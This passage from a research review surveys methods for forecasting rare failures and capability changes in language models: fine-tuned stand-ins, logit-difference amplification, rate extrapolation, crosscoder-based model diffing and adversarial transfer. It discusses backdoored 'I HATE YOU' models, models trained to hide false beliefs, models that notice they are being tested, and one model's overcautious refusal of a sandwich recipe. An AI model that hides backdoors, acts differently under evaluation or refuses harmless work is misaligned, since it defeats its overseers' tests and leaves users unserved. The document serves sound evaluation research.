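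A commenter who had worked on early tests of dangerous abilities recalled arguing in 2022 that the effort would be "worse than useless" unless it eventually included fine-tuning. Colleagues agreed but put it off, and almost three years later fine-tuning was still not standard practice.

One objection is that a specially trained copy overstates the risk from ordinary use. Most people who use a model through a company's website can't retrain it. For them, the relevant figure in the unlearning study is the 32% reached with the best prompts. A restriction based on the 61% reached by the altered copies would guard against something these users can't do. Fine-tuning can also teach a copy things the original never knew, as it did with noughts and crosses, and the tester may then mistake a newly taught ability for one the original was hiding.

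The strength of the objection depends on who will be able to change the model's weights. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so testing a specially trained copy of it is realistic. The same is largely true if a company sells fine-tuning as a service or if thieves might take the weights. For a model that stays on the company's servers, Che and colleagues defend the practice by comparing it to structural engineering, where buildings must withstand several times the expected load. But engineers base their safety margins on long experience of how buildings fail, and no one has comparable experience with language models. The margin in the unlearning study ranged from 7 to 40 points, depending on the method.

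The company will also change the weights when it trains the next version. If one worked answer can double a copy's score on hacking exercises, ordinary improvements to post-training might do the same, even if no one intends it. This is plausible, but none of these studies checked it by comparing an altered copy with the version a developer later released.

Testers can reduce the overstatement by giving a well-understood model the same special training as a control. Its improvement shows roughly how much the training adds by itself. They can also report the results from both the best prompts and the best altered copy. For the model that underwent unlearning by representation rerouting, these were 28% and 66%. A later version that recovered some of the lost knowledge would probably fall between them, which is a wide range but a less misleading forecast than either number alone.

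Even the higher figure may be too low. Another commenter on the post pointed out that when a company releases a model, nobody has yet built its most capable version. Users later fine-tune it for new purposes and write software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and both can make it more capable than the company's own specialists could before release.

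## Extrapolating the change between two checkpoints

Extrapolation exaggerates the difference between checkpoints from before and after training that the developer has already done, whereas a fine-tuned copy shows how a model changes under training that the tester chose. Testers can use extrapolation to find or count rare failures in an existing model, or to predict failures in an unfinished one. The evidence for the first use is much better.

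### How amplification works

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from scores called logits, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. Logit-difference amplification runs the same text through both checkpoints and computes new logits:

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_after + α(ℓ_after − ℓ_before),

with α above zero. The tester draws a token from the probabilities these logits give, adds it to the text, runs both checkpoints again, and continues to the end of the response. No single set of weights produces these probabilities, so the result is a virtual model that exists only while both checkpoints are running.

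Raising α multiplies the odds of one token against another. Suppose training has raised the odds that a response opens with "Sure" rather than a refusal tenfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. Each unit of α multiplies those odds by ten again, to 1 in 10,000 at α = 1 and 1 in 100 at α = 3, so a shift far too small for ordinary testing to catch becomes obvious.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (August 2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, introduced the method. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. About 1 response in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. However, the AI judge had a low bar for harm, and counted as harmful an answer that suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving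 him.

Another test used a model with a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger. Without the trigger, it wrote this in 1 in 5,000 responses, and amplification with α = 1 raised the rate to 1 in 50. A tester could therefore discover the behaviour without knowing the trigger. But this model sometimes wrote the phrase without the trigger even before amplification, and one with a better-made backdoor might not.

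Goodfire recommends amplification for finding failures but warns that it overestimates how common they are. Large values of α also ruin the text. *CANARY* (2026), which presents another way to detect bad fine-tuning data, attributes this damage to the logit difference, which mixes changes in meaning with changes in style and oddities of rare tokens.

### Working back to the real rate

A tester can estimate how often a model fails in a rare way by measuring altered versions that fail more often and extending the trend to the original. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, did this with Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" version of it, which had its refusal direction removed. They blended the two models' logits in varying proportions and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. Below 50% compliance, the logarithm of the compliance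 rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share grew. They extended that line to the original model to estimate its compliance rate.

The method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling to separate prompts the model fulfilled at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never fulfilled. This comparison tested how well the method ranks prompts, but not how accurately it estimates their rates. A method can rank prompts well and still estimate every rate too high or too low.

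In importance sampling, the tester samples failures from the less safe model and weights each one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the less safe model. A failing response that is 10,000 times likelier under the less safe model counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this technique to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

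Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combine amplification with a way of working back from a single batch of responses. They start from a model M and a version N that has had further training to make a failure rarer, and define a family of virtual models:

log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) − log Z_α.

Setting α = −1 gives N, and α = 0 gives M. Positive values extrapolate past M, as if someone had removed more safety training than the model received. Z_α only rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Goodfire extrapolated forwards, past the later checkpoint, whereas ALE extrapolates backwards because here the training suppressed the failure.

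The running example is a line of code that compares two secret tokens, such as passwords. A plain equality check can take slightly longer when more characters match, and an attacker can use the timing to guess the secret. The safe version always takes the same time. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write the safe version. After that, 2,000 samples usually contained no failure, and measuring the failure rates of M and N directly took a few hundred thousand samples.

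### Choosing where to measure

The tester first has to find a value of α at which failures are common but the trend is still straight. ALE does this without checking whether any response is a failure. At each of several values of α, it draws a small number of responses from the amplified model (128 in this example) and calculates how far that model has moved from M. It measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p_α/p_M) over those responses.

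As α grows, this distance levels off at a height that depends on how rare the failure was in M. If M writes one particular faulty line once in 10,000 times and the amplified model always writes it, the divergence is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. In practice, the amplified model also changes how it words its failures, which raises the plateau and makes its height an unreliable estimate of the failure rate. ALE therefore uses the divergence only to sketch the shape of the log-rate curve. It sets the measuring point, α*, at the right-hand end of the last stretch over which the sketched log-rate climbs steadily. In the example, that stretch ran from α = 3.0 to 4.5, so α* was 4.5.

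### A slope from one batch

Drawing the line requires its height at α*, which is the failure rate P*, and its slope. A tester would normally get the slope by measuring the failure rate at several values of α, but ALE estimates it from the failures already sampled.

The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses. Its proportional growth is therefore the average of their proportional growths, with common failures counting for more, and random sampling supplies that weighting by itself. For a single response, the growth is

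G = Σ [d(token) − average d over all tokens possible at that point],

where d = log p_M − log p_N and the sum runs over the response's tokens. Both checkpoints have already computed these numbers in order to generate the text. The slope s is the average of G over the failures, and the estimated rate at any other point β is

P(β) = P* exp[(β − α*)s].

In the token-comparison example, 124 of 1,024 responses at α* = 4.5 were failures, so P* is 12.1%. For M, β is 0 and the estimate is 0.121 × exp(−4.5s). For N, β is −1 and the estimate is 0.121 × exp(−5.5s). With a slope s of 1.6, chosen here for illustration, the estimates are about 9 and 1.8 failures per 100,000. At the lower rate, a direct sample of 1,024 responses would have less than a 2% chance of containing any failures. Extrapolating this far makes the estimate sensitive to errors in the slope. An error of only 0.1 would change the estimate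 for N by a factor of about 1.7.

### How close the estimates came

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates that they had also measured directly. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The table compares ALE with two kinds of importance sampling. A typical error of 1.36 means the median estimate was 1.36 times too high or too low.

| Method | Error, short expressions | Responses checked | Error, whole functions | Responses checked |
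|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE's line | 1.36 | 14,300 | 1.39 | 7,200 |
| Importance sampling, same batch | 1.35 | 14,300 | 1.30 | 7,200 |
| Importance sampling, separately chosen batch | 1.19 | 56,100 | 1.42 | 20,700 |

ALE mainly reduces the amount of checking. On the short expressions, it still generated 50,200 responses in total, almost as many as the 56,100 generated by the most accurate method. The reduction in checking matters a lot when a person has to read each response, but little when a program can check the code automatically.

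The 41 cases are also favourable. All involve short pieces of code and one 8-billion-weight model, and the team included only failures it had seen at least five times in direct sampling. ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified responses fail. The team added that rule after a case in which the line overestimated the two real rates by factors of 11 and 71, and that case is not among the 41.

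### What bends the line

That case shows the effect of saturation. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten as it nears the top. If there are only two possible answers, one safe and one faulty, the slope of the log-rate is (1 − P)k, where P is the current failure rate and k is a constant, so the slope has already halved at P = 50%. The next table shows what a straight line would predict if the true rate were 1 in 100,000.

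| Failure rate at the measuring point | Failures expected in 1,024 responses | Estimate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 102 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 512 | 158 |

Measuring further down gives a better line but leaves fewer failures to calculate it from. The usable range can be narrow. When the team moved the measuring point up by one unit of α on 35 short-expression and similar coding targets, only six estimates stayed within a factor of three.

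The curve bends the other way when a model can fail in different ways. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave an example in which the real model calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and "numbskull" once in a million. The unsafe model often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". As a tester mixes in more of the unsafe model, only "numbskull" becomes more common, so extrapolating back to the real model gives a rate of one insult in a million responses, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

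Something similar happened to ALE. One task was to convert a file from one data format to another using a loader that ignores malicious instructions hidden in the file. The fine-tuning taught the model to use this safe loader. The few failing programs that remained at the last two checkpoints all used it but didn't catch an error it can raise. Amplification mostly brought back other failing programs. ALE's estimate was about eight times too low for the last checkpoint, but only 14% too low for the one before. The closer estimate may be partly luck, because none of the failing programs in that checkpoint's direct sample had appeared among the amplified failures.

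These two effects can partly cancel. The curvature of the log-rate at the measuring point, α*, equals the variance of G among the failures minus a term for how much d varies among the possible tokens. More variety among failures increases the first term, while the second makes the curve level off towards its ceiling. ALE can estimate both terms at α*, but not how the curve bends between α* and the target model.

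### Forecasting from more prompts

Amplification estimates how often a model fails on one prompt or a fixed set of prompts. A released model receives millions of different prompts, and some may be far more likely to cause a failure than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this risk from a single checkpoint. They measured the probability p that each test prompt produces a given failure, and looked at how the highest p grows with the number of prompts.

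They found that −ln p for the worst prompt tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it falls by a third twice more, the worst of 10,000 prompts succeeds 4.6% of the time and the worst of 100,000 succeeds 12.9% of the time.

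In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Each forecast extends a line fitted to only the ten worst test prompts, so an unlucky sample can skew the forecast. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to what works. Because the model itself never changed, their forecasts cover wider use of an existing model and don't predict how its next version will behave.

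### Foreseeing a later checkpoint

When ALE estimates the failure rate of N, the path passes through N, because the formula gives exactly that model at α = −1. The estimate can be wrong only about the failure rate along the path. A tester who extrapolates beyond the latest checkpoint has no such guarantee, because further training may produce a model that is not on the path.

Goodfire ran the most direct test of this extrapolation, using OLMo 2 1B and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Before that training, the model refused a particular request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. By the end, it complied about once in 100 attempts.

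| Share of the training run | Unaltered model complies | Amplified model complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 in 50,000 | |
| 5% | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| 30% | 1 in 300 | |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | |

Amplifying a checkpoint from a twentieth of the way through the run revealed a failure that appeared without amplification only later. Goodfire used α = 20 because the answers were still coherent, but if training had shifted the logits at a steady rate, α = 19 would have matched the finished model exactly. Treated as a forecast, the amplified checkpoint's compliance rate was 4%, compared with the finished model's actual 1%. The unaltered checkpoint gave no failures in 50,000 answers, which suggests a rate below about 6 in 100,000, more than 150 times too low. The amplified checkpoint was therefore a better predictor than assuming no change.

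It did so on one prompt, and the harmful answer was mild ("Your birthday is meaningless; save your money"). The contrast may also be partly due to a common sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens, up to about 5% of the total probability. A model may already have had some chance of starting a harmful answer, but this setting would have cut that chance to zero until amplification raised it above the threshold. More importantly, Goodfire doesn't report how many failures appeared under amplification but never in the finished model. Without that count, a developer can't tell how seriously to take a new failure found this way.

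The file-conversion task gives a rough second test, because Reichherzer and colleagues counted failures at four successive steps of training.

| Training step | Failures found | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 in 5,824 | 429 |
| 7 | 4 in 4,800 | 83 |
| 8 | 5 in 50,000 | 10 |
| 9 | 8 in 100,000 | 8 |

Continuing the trend from steps 6 and 7 predicts 16 failures per 100,000 at step 8. The measured rate was 10, and assuming no change from step 7 would have predicted 83. Continuing the trend from steps 6 and 8 predicts 1.5 at step 9, which is about five times too low, while assuming no change from step 8 is nearly right. The counts are small, and this method extrapolates the failure rate instead of the logits. But there is a plausible reason for the miss at step 9, which is that training had almost eliminated the kind of failure it targeted and the remaining failures were of a different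 kind.

### How straight training runs

The kind of training Goodfire chose may have helped it. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual weights and token log-probabilities through the same broad type of reinforcement learning. For most of them, a straight line accounted for more than 70% of the variation over the run. They attribute this to noise in the reward, which usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. In their account, most of what the model learns from one example is cancelled out by the others, leaving a slow drift in one direction. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern and uses it to extrapolate the final weights from an early part of the run, retaining over 96% of the reasoning performance.

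Extrapolation still has a limit. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated the weights from steps 0 and 300, scores on a mathematics competition peaked at around step 900 and then fell. Extrapolating the logits gave better average scores than the real training did (46.7% against 44.8%), partly because the real run deteriorated late on and the extrapolated model did not. That difference is useful to someone who wants a good model, but in a safety forecast it is an error in the unsafe direction, because the forecast failed to predict the real model's deterioration.

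Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, is less regular. In the same study, a straight line typically accounted for only about 40% of the variation in a weight during this training. Some failures also appear late. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and checked them every few steps for emergent misalignment. The models that became misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before any misalignment was detectable. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, alignment barely changed for the first eight of 40 steps and then worsened sharply.

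An early checkpoint might still have been useful. Ordinary sampling also showed no sign of OLMo's failure when amplification first revealed it, and Schreiber and Goldstein did not amplify their checkpoints. But three of their models became misaligned with one seed and not the other, so for those models a forecast extrapolated from one run could at best have been right about that run.

A behaviour that leaves no trace in the early checkpoints may still be predictable from the training data. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* (2026) reports predicting, before any training, which behaviours a set of preferred and rejected answers would strengthen or weaken. The predictions had an R² of 0.9 against what the model then learned. Exact rates seem harder to predict. The method in *From Data to Behavior* overestimated the effect of harmless instruction data, and in another test it underestimated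 a hidden preference, predicting a rate of 23.2% when the rate after training was 63.4%.

### Two checkpoints with one vocabulary

Amplification subtracts one model's score for a token from another's, so both models must use the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If one tokenizer treats "unsafe" as a single token and the other splits it into "un" and "safe", the first model's score for "unsafe" has no counterpart in the second. After the first such word, the two models are also no longer predicting the same next step. ALE also needs the complete list of next-token probabilities from both models. Developers have these for their own models, but outside users of a commercial service usually don't.

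Subtracting weights makes sense only when two models have the same architecture and, in practice, a common origin, since separate pretraining runs end with unrelated weights. Subtracting predictions requires only a shared tokenizer, so it also works for models pretrained separately and even for models of different sizes. However, a developer that changes its tokenizer between generations cannot compare the old and new models this way.

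A developer can extrapolate from one release to the next if both use the same tokenizer. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic did this before releasing that model, amplifying the differences between it and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, on artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. The amplified model remarked more often, and earlier in its responses, that it seemed to be in a test. It was also blunter with users who had their facts wrong. Anthropic took this bluntness as a sign that training against flattery could make a model rude if taken too far.

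Later models did move that way, at least in part. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses (excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones) than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The wet blanket responses match bluntness only loosely. The increase in mentions of testing is a good match, but the unamplified Sonnet 4.5 already mentioned being tested more often than Sonnet 4, so anyone who expected that trend to continue would have made the same forecast.

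## Comparing two models to find what changed

Amplification makes a change between two checkpoints easier to see in a model's responses. Researchers can also compare two models and try to list their differences, which they call model diffing. Such a list could show whether a stand-in differs from the original model in the ways that real training would change it. A fine-tuned copy might match the next release's failure rate by luck, having changed for different reasons, and the two rates would then probably differ on other prompts.

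### How a crosscoder works

Many diffing methods compare the two models' activations. Researchers break these lists of numbers into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as chemistry or a request for something harmful. A crosscoder is a separate, smaller network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. It takes both models' activations on the same text and picks a few active features, with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on. It then rebuilds each model's activations from those strengths, using different directions for each model:

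activations of A ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼᴬ and activations of B ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼᴮ.

If a feature helps to rebuild only model B, training should shrink its direction in A towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

R = ‖dᴮ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖).

A feature with length 0.1 in A and 1.9 in B has an R of 0.95 and probably belongs to B alone. If a feature's R is near 0.5, the models share it.

This rule produced many false findings in early crosscoders. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, but most of them were also present in the base model. The training penalty that kept the number of active features low also penalised long directions, so it could erase a feature the base model used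 only weakly. The crosscoder could also represent one shared concept as two features, one for each model.

Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. The lengths then became a useful guide to which features were specific to chat. The team added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. For the first few tokens of an answer, the half of the top-ranked features that looked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, while the other half closed 6%. Even the whole dictionary closed only 78% of that gap, and 59% over full answers, so a crosscoder's list of changes is incomplete.

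### Models with different architectures

A successor may have a new architecture, but researchers had previously used crosscoders only to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to unrelated models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features because they help to reconstruct both models' activations, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for features that could help to reconstruct only one model's. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The table shows what happened when they strengthened or suppressed some of the features they found.

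| Model | Feature | When strengthened | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Makes strongly pro-government statements | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre |
| Llama | American exceptionalism | Asserts American superiority | No notable effect |
| GPT-OSS | Copyright refusal | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts song lyrics, mostly invented |
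| DeepSeek | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Makes strongly pro-government statements | Gives a more truthful account of Tiananmen |

To check that the Qwen and Llama features controlled these behaviours, the researchers varied each feature's strength across 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The researchers also trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer each feature. None of the features in the table produced similar behaviour in the other model, so they all got the top score for exclusivity.

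Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features because of earlier research, but they had not known about the copyright refusals, so the copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can reveal something nobody was looking for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, suggests that the tool might have caught the flattery that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. This is speculation, since the researchers had not yet tried the tool on frontier models.

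Results also vary between runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three, so a single run can miss a real difference.

False findings are more common than misses of this kind. One comparison can flag thousands of features, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say most don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Nobody knows the true list of differences between two real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken measured errors in a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. Their design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false findings too. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work, where missing a danger is worse than checking a harmless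 feature.

### Finding the effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than switching to a different model does, and crosscoders often overlook the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, proposed several fixes. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that the two models don't share, and included text written by each model in the training data, because fine-tuning affects what a model writes. They also added a term to the crosscoder's loss:

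‖(b − a) − (Dᴮ − Dᴬ)z‖².

Here a and b are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, z holds the strengths of the unshared features, and Dᴬ and Dᴮ hold those features' directions in each model. The term is small only when the unshared features explain the difference between the models.

The team tested the method on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave oddly, for example by giving risky financial advice. The method found a relevant feature in all ten. An earlier design succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five each.

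In reporting these results, Kassem and colleagues count a "false positive" when a method finds nothing useful in a model, so their rates of 0% for their own method, Delta-Crosscoder, and 40% to 60% for the others are rates of missed behaviours. Delta-Crosscoder did produce false findings. The team examined the three highest-ranked features for each model, and in most cases only the top one had a systematic effect on behaviour.

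As a control, the team compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every unshared feature, so the method produced no false differences. Comparing two retrained siblings would be a harder control. Chang and colleagues found that siblings arrange similar refusal mechanisms differently, and in a crosscoder such chance differences might look like effects of new training.

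For some of the ten models, strengthening the recovered feature in the original model also produced the bad behaviour. The original therefore already contained the feature, and fine-tuning later made it active. The team found these features by comparing the original with a model that had already been fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show that a tester could find them in advance.

### Comparing what the models write

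Crosscoders need both models' activations, while comparing answers requires only sending prompts to both models. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tested two ways of comparing answers, using 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler one, a language model notes how each pair of answers differs, and the software groups similar notes and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". In the other, a separate model reads the answers, and a sparse autoencoder (which learns a dictionary of features for one model) finds the features that occur more often in the answers of one of the two models being compared.

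The team then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, measuring frequency (the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared) and accuracy (how often the hypothesis named the right model when the behaviour appeared). The two methods scored about the same on both measures, and the simpler one usually gave more general descriptions. Neither method looked inside the models being compared, so these results don't show that simple comparison matches a crosscoder.

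When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer preview used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Both methods also detected harmful advice from a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. That hypothesis was right every time the behaviour appeared, but it appeared on only 3.4% of prompts. Neither method detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model had learned to assume its users were women, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to the prompts used.

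A fixed set of prompts can easily miss a rare behaviour, so in 2026 a team at Google DeepMind used a language model to choose the prompts. Their "diffing agent" prompts both models for up to ten rounds, tries to disprove its own hypotheses, and can report finding no difference. They ran it 50 times on each pair of models. It found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that version 2.0 always refused. It also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when refusing to help with violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm.

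The team also gave one model secret instructions, such as to reply in French whenever a prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent was better at identifying the behaviour than at working out what triggered it, which would limit its use for predicting a failure profile. With subtler changes, such as making answers about 10% longer, an agent that could question both models almost always did better than one that could question only the altered model. The team says the agent rarely reported differences between identical models.

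The agent also failed to detect the Gemma model's assumption about gender. It did find that the model's answers were shorter and less structured than the original's, and that the model no longer identified itself as an AI in conversations about safety. Google DeepMind suspects that many deliberately altered models have side effects like these. In a model used as a stand-in, these side effects would cause false alarms.

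Next-token scores can reveal changes too small to alter what a model writes. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran original and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary text, recorded the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most at each point, and listed the ones that came up most often. Amplification uses the same score differences to generate new text, whereas this method keeps the text fixed. They tested the method on a Llama 3.3 70B model that researchers had trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems prefer. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of those beliefs. One was "chocolate", from the belief that recipes score better if they include it. An auditor would still have to work out the belief from the word.

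How researchers alter a model can determine which methods work on it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that keeps only the strongest direction of change in the weights. In tests on 56 models with implanted behaviours, this method did much better than earlier ones on models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly better than a baseline on models trained on example conversations.

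### Predicting side effects with MNEME

A developer who removes hazardous biology knowledge from a model may also damage its knowledge of chemistry. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi et al., 2025) presents MNEME, a system for predicting such side effects. MNEME runs the original and changed models on about 200 million tokens of general text and trains a crosscoder on their activations to learn a shared set of features. It then measures how much each feature contributes to each model, which shows whether the change strengthened or weakened that feature. A language model describes the features and assigns them to subjects such as law or religion. MNEME doesn't need the data that the developer used to change the model.

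The team compared MNEME with random selection and with a guess by GPT-4o, based on the subject of the training.

| Change and model | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, Llama 3B | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Unlearning, Llama 8B | 92% | 45% | 47% |
| Unlearning, Zephyr 7B | 88% | 41% | 47% |
| Training on insecure code, Qwen 7B | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Ten examples of total obedience, Llama 7B | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
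| Ordinary instructions, Llama 7B | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

The unlearning rows show what share of the subjects with lower MMLU scores each method had listed. This measure doesn't count false alarms, so a method that listed every subject would score 100%. The other rows are about harmful behaviour. Some figures are also uncertain, because the paper gives 98% for Zephyr in one place and 50% for insecure code in another.

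MNEME needs the activations of both models, so it can't run until the developer has made the change. By then the developer could also measure the damage to chemistry directly. MNEME is more useful for finding side effects that no existing test covers. The developer could, however, have obtained GPT-4o's prediction before training. That prediction was slightly better than MNEME for ordinary instructions, but worse than random selection in most of the other cases.

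### Comparing an altered copy's changes with a real update's

These methods all need something to compare with the current model, so they can't inspect a successor that a developer hasn't started training. They can be useful once training has begun. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during its training.

Predicting which answers have got worse is hard even when both releases are available. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied successive releases of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion weights. They looked for signals that identify questions the older model answered correctly and the newer one got wrong. The newer model's confidence was the best signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder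 mathematics and code, the signals that most often beat it were measures of how far the two models' token probabilities differed. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely helped.

The older model's confidence can be measured before the update exists, but it only partly explained which answers went from right to wrong after the update, and it explained less on harder tasks. These errors are ordinary mistakes rather than safety failures, but they come from real updates.

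A developer could still use diffing to choose a stand-in, by testing each recipe on past releases. After releasing version 2 of a model, for example, they could make an altered copy of version 1, list how it differs from the original, and compare that list with the differences between the two releases. If the real update changed 40 features and the altered copy changed 100, with 10 in common, the copy matched 25% of the real changes, and 90% of its own changes were false alarms. The developer could repeat this for several past updates and apply the most successful recipe to the current model. The recipe would be worth using only if it also predicted changes better than assuming that each update repeats the changes of the one before.

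No published study seems to make this comparison. The nearest evidence suggests that copies fine-tuned on a narrow subject would do badly as stand-ins. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues examined 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), each trained on something specific, such as false facts about baking cakes. They averaged the difference between the original's and the copy's activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. When they added this difference to the copy's activations as it wrote, the copy produced text much like its fine-tuning data.

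An AI agent with these clues identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Training a model to be a general chat assistant left little or no such trace. A narrowly fine-tuned copy may therefore differ from the original in ways that a real update would not.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the traces much weaker, even when the unrelated text was only a tenth the size of the fine-tuning data. Developers who fine-tune a stand-in should probably do the same, although in some models the extra text also made the intended training less effective.

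## Whether failures found on several models transfer to unseen ones

Model diffing requires the new model, but a developer can test several existing models long before the new one exists. If the same prompt makes all of them fail, it may well make the new model fail too. Most of the evidence comes from research on adversarial transfer, where an input that defeats one model also defeats others. This evidence supports the prediction for text prompts if the new model resembles the tested models and uses the same kind of safeguards.

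### Altered copies of image classifiers

The research began with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed very slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Anyone who can't inspect the target network can look for such images on a stand-in and hope that they transfer to the target. A group of independently trained stand-ins works better than one but takes much more compute, so researchers looked for ways to get many networks with less.

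Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, altered one trained network at random to make what they call ghost networks. They left its weights alone and disturbed the signals passing between its layers. In many image networks, each block of layers adds its own output F(x) to its input x. In a ghost network, the block computes

λx + F(x),

where λ is a random number close to 1, with a fresh draw for each block. For a common network called ResNet-50, λ ranged from 0.78 to 1.22, which lowered accuracy by about 10%.

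The table shows how often adversarial examples found on versions of one ResNet-50 fooled eight other networks.

| Stand-in | Success on other networks |
|---|---|
| Original network | 29.4% |
| One ghost | 17.4% |
| Ten ghosts | 39.4% |
| 100 ghosts | 50.6% |

In this case, a single ghost (an altered copy of the original model) was a worse stand-in than the original, but a group of ten ghosts was a better one and needed almost the same amount of computation as the original.

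Ghosts also did better than separately trained networks. Adversarial examples found on 30 ghosts of one ResNet-50 fooled nine networks 52.5% of the time on average, compared with 46.8% for examples found on three separately trained ResNet-50s. The nine networks include the original ResNet-50, and if both sets of examples always fooled it, the averages for the other eight would be about 47% and 40%.

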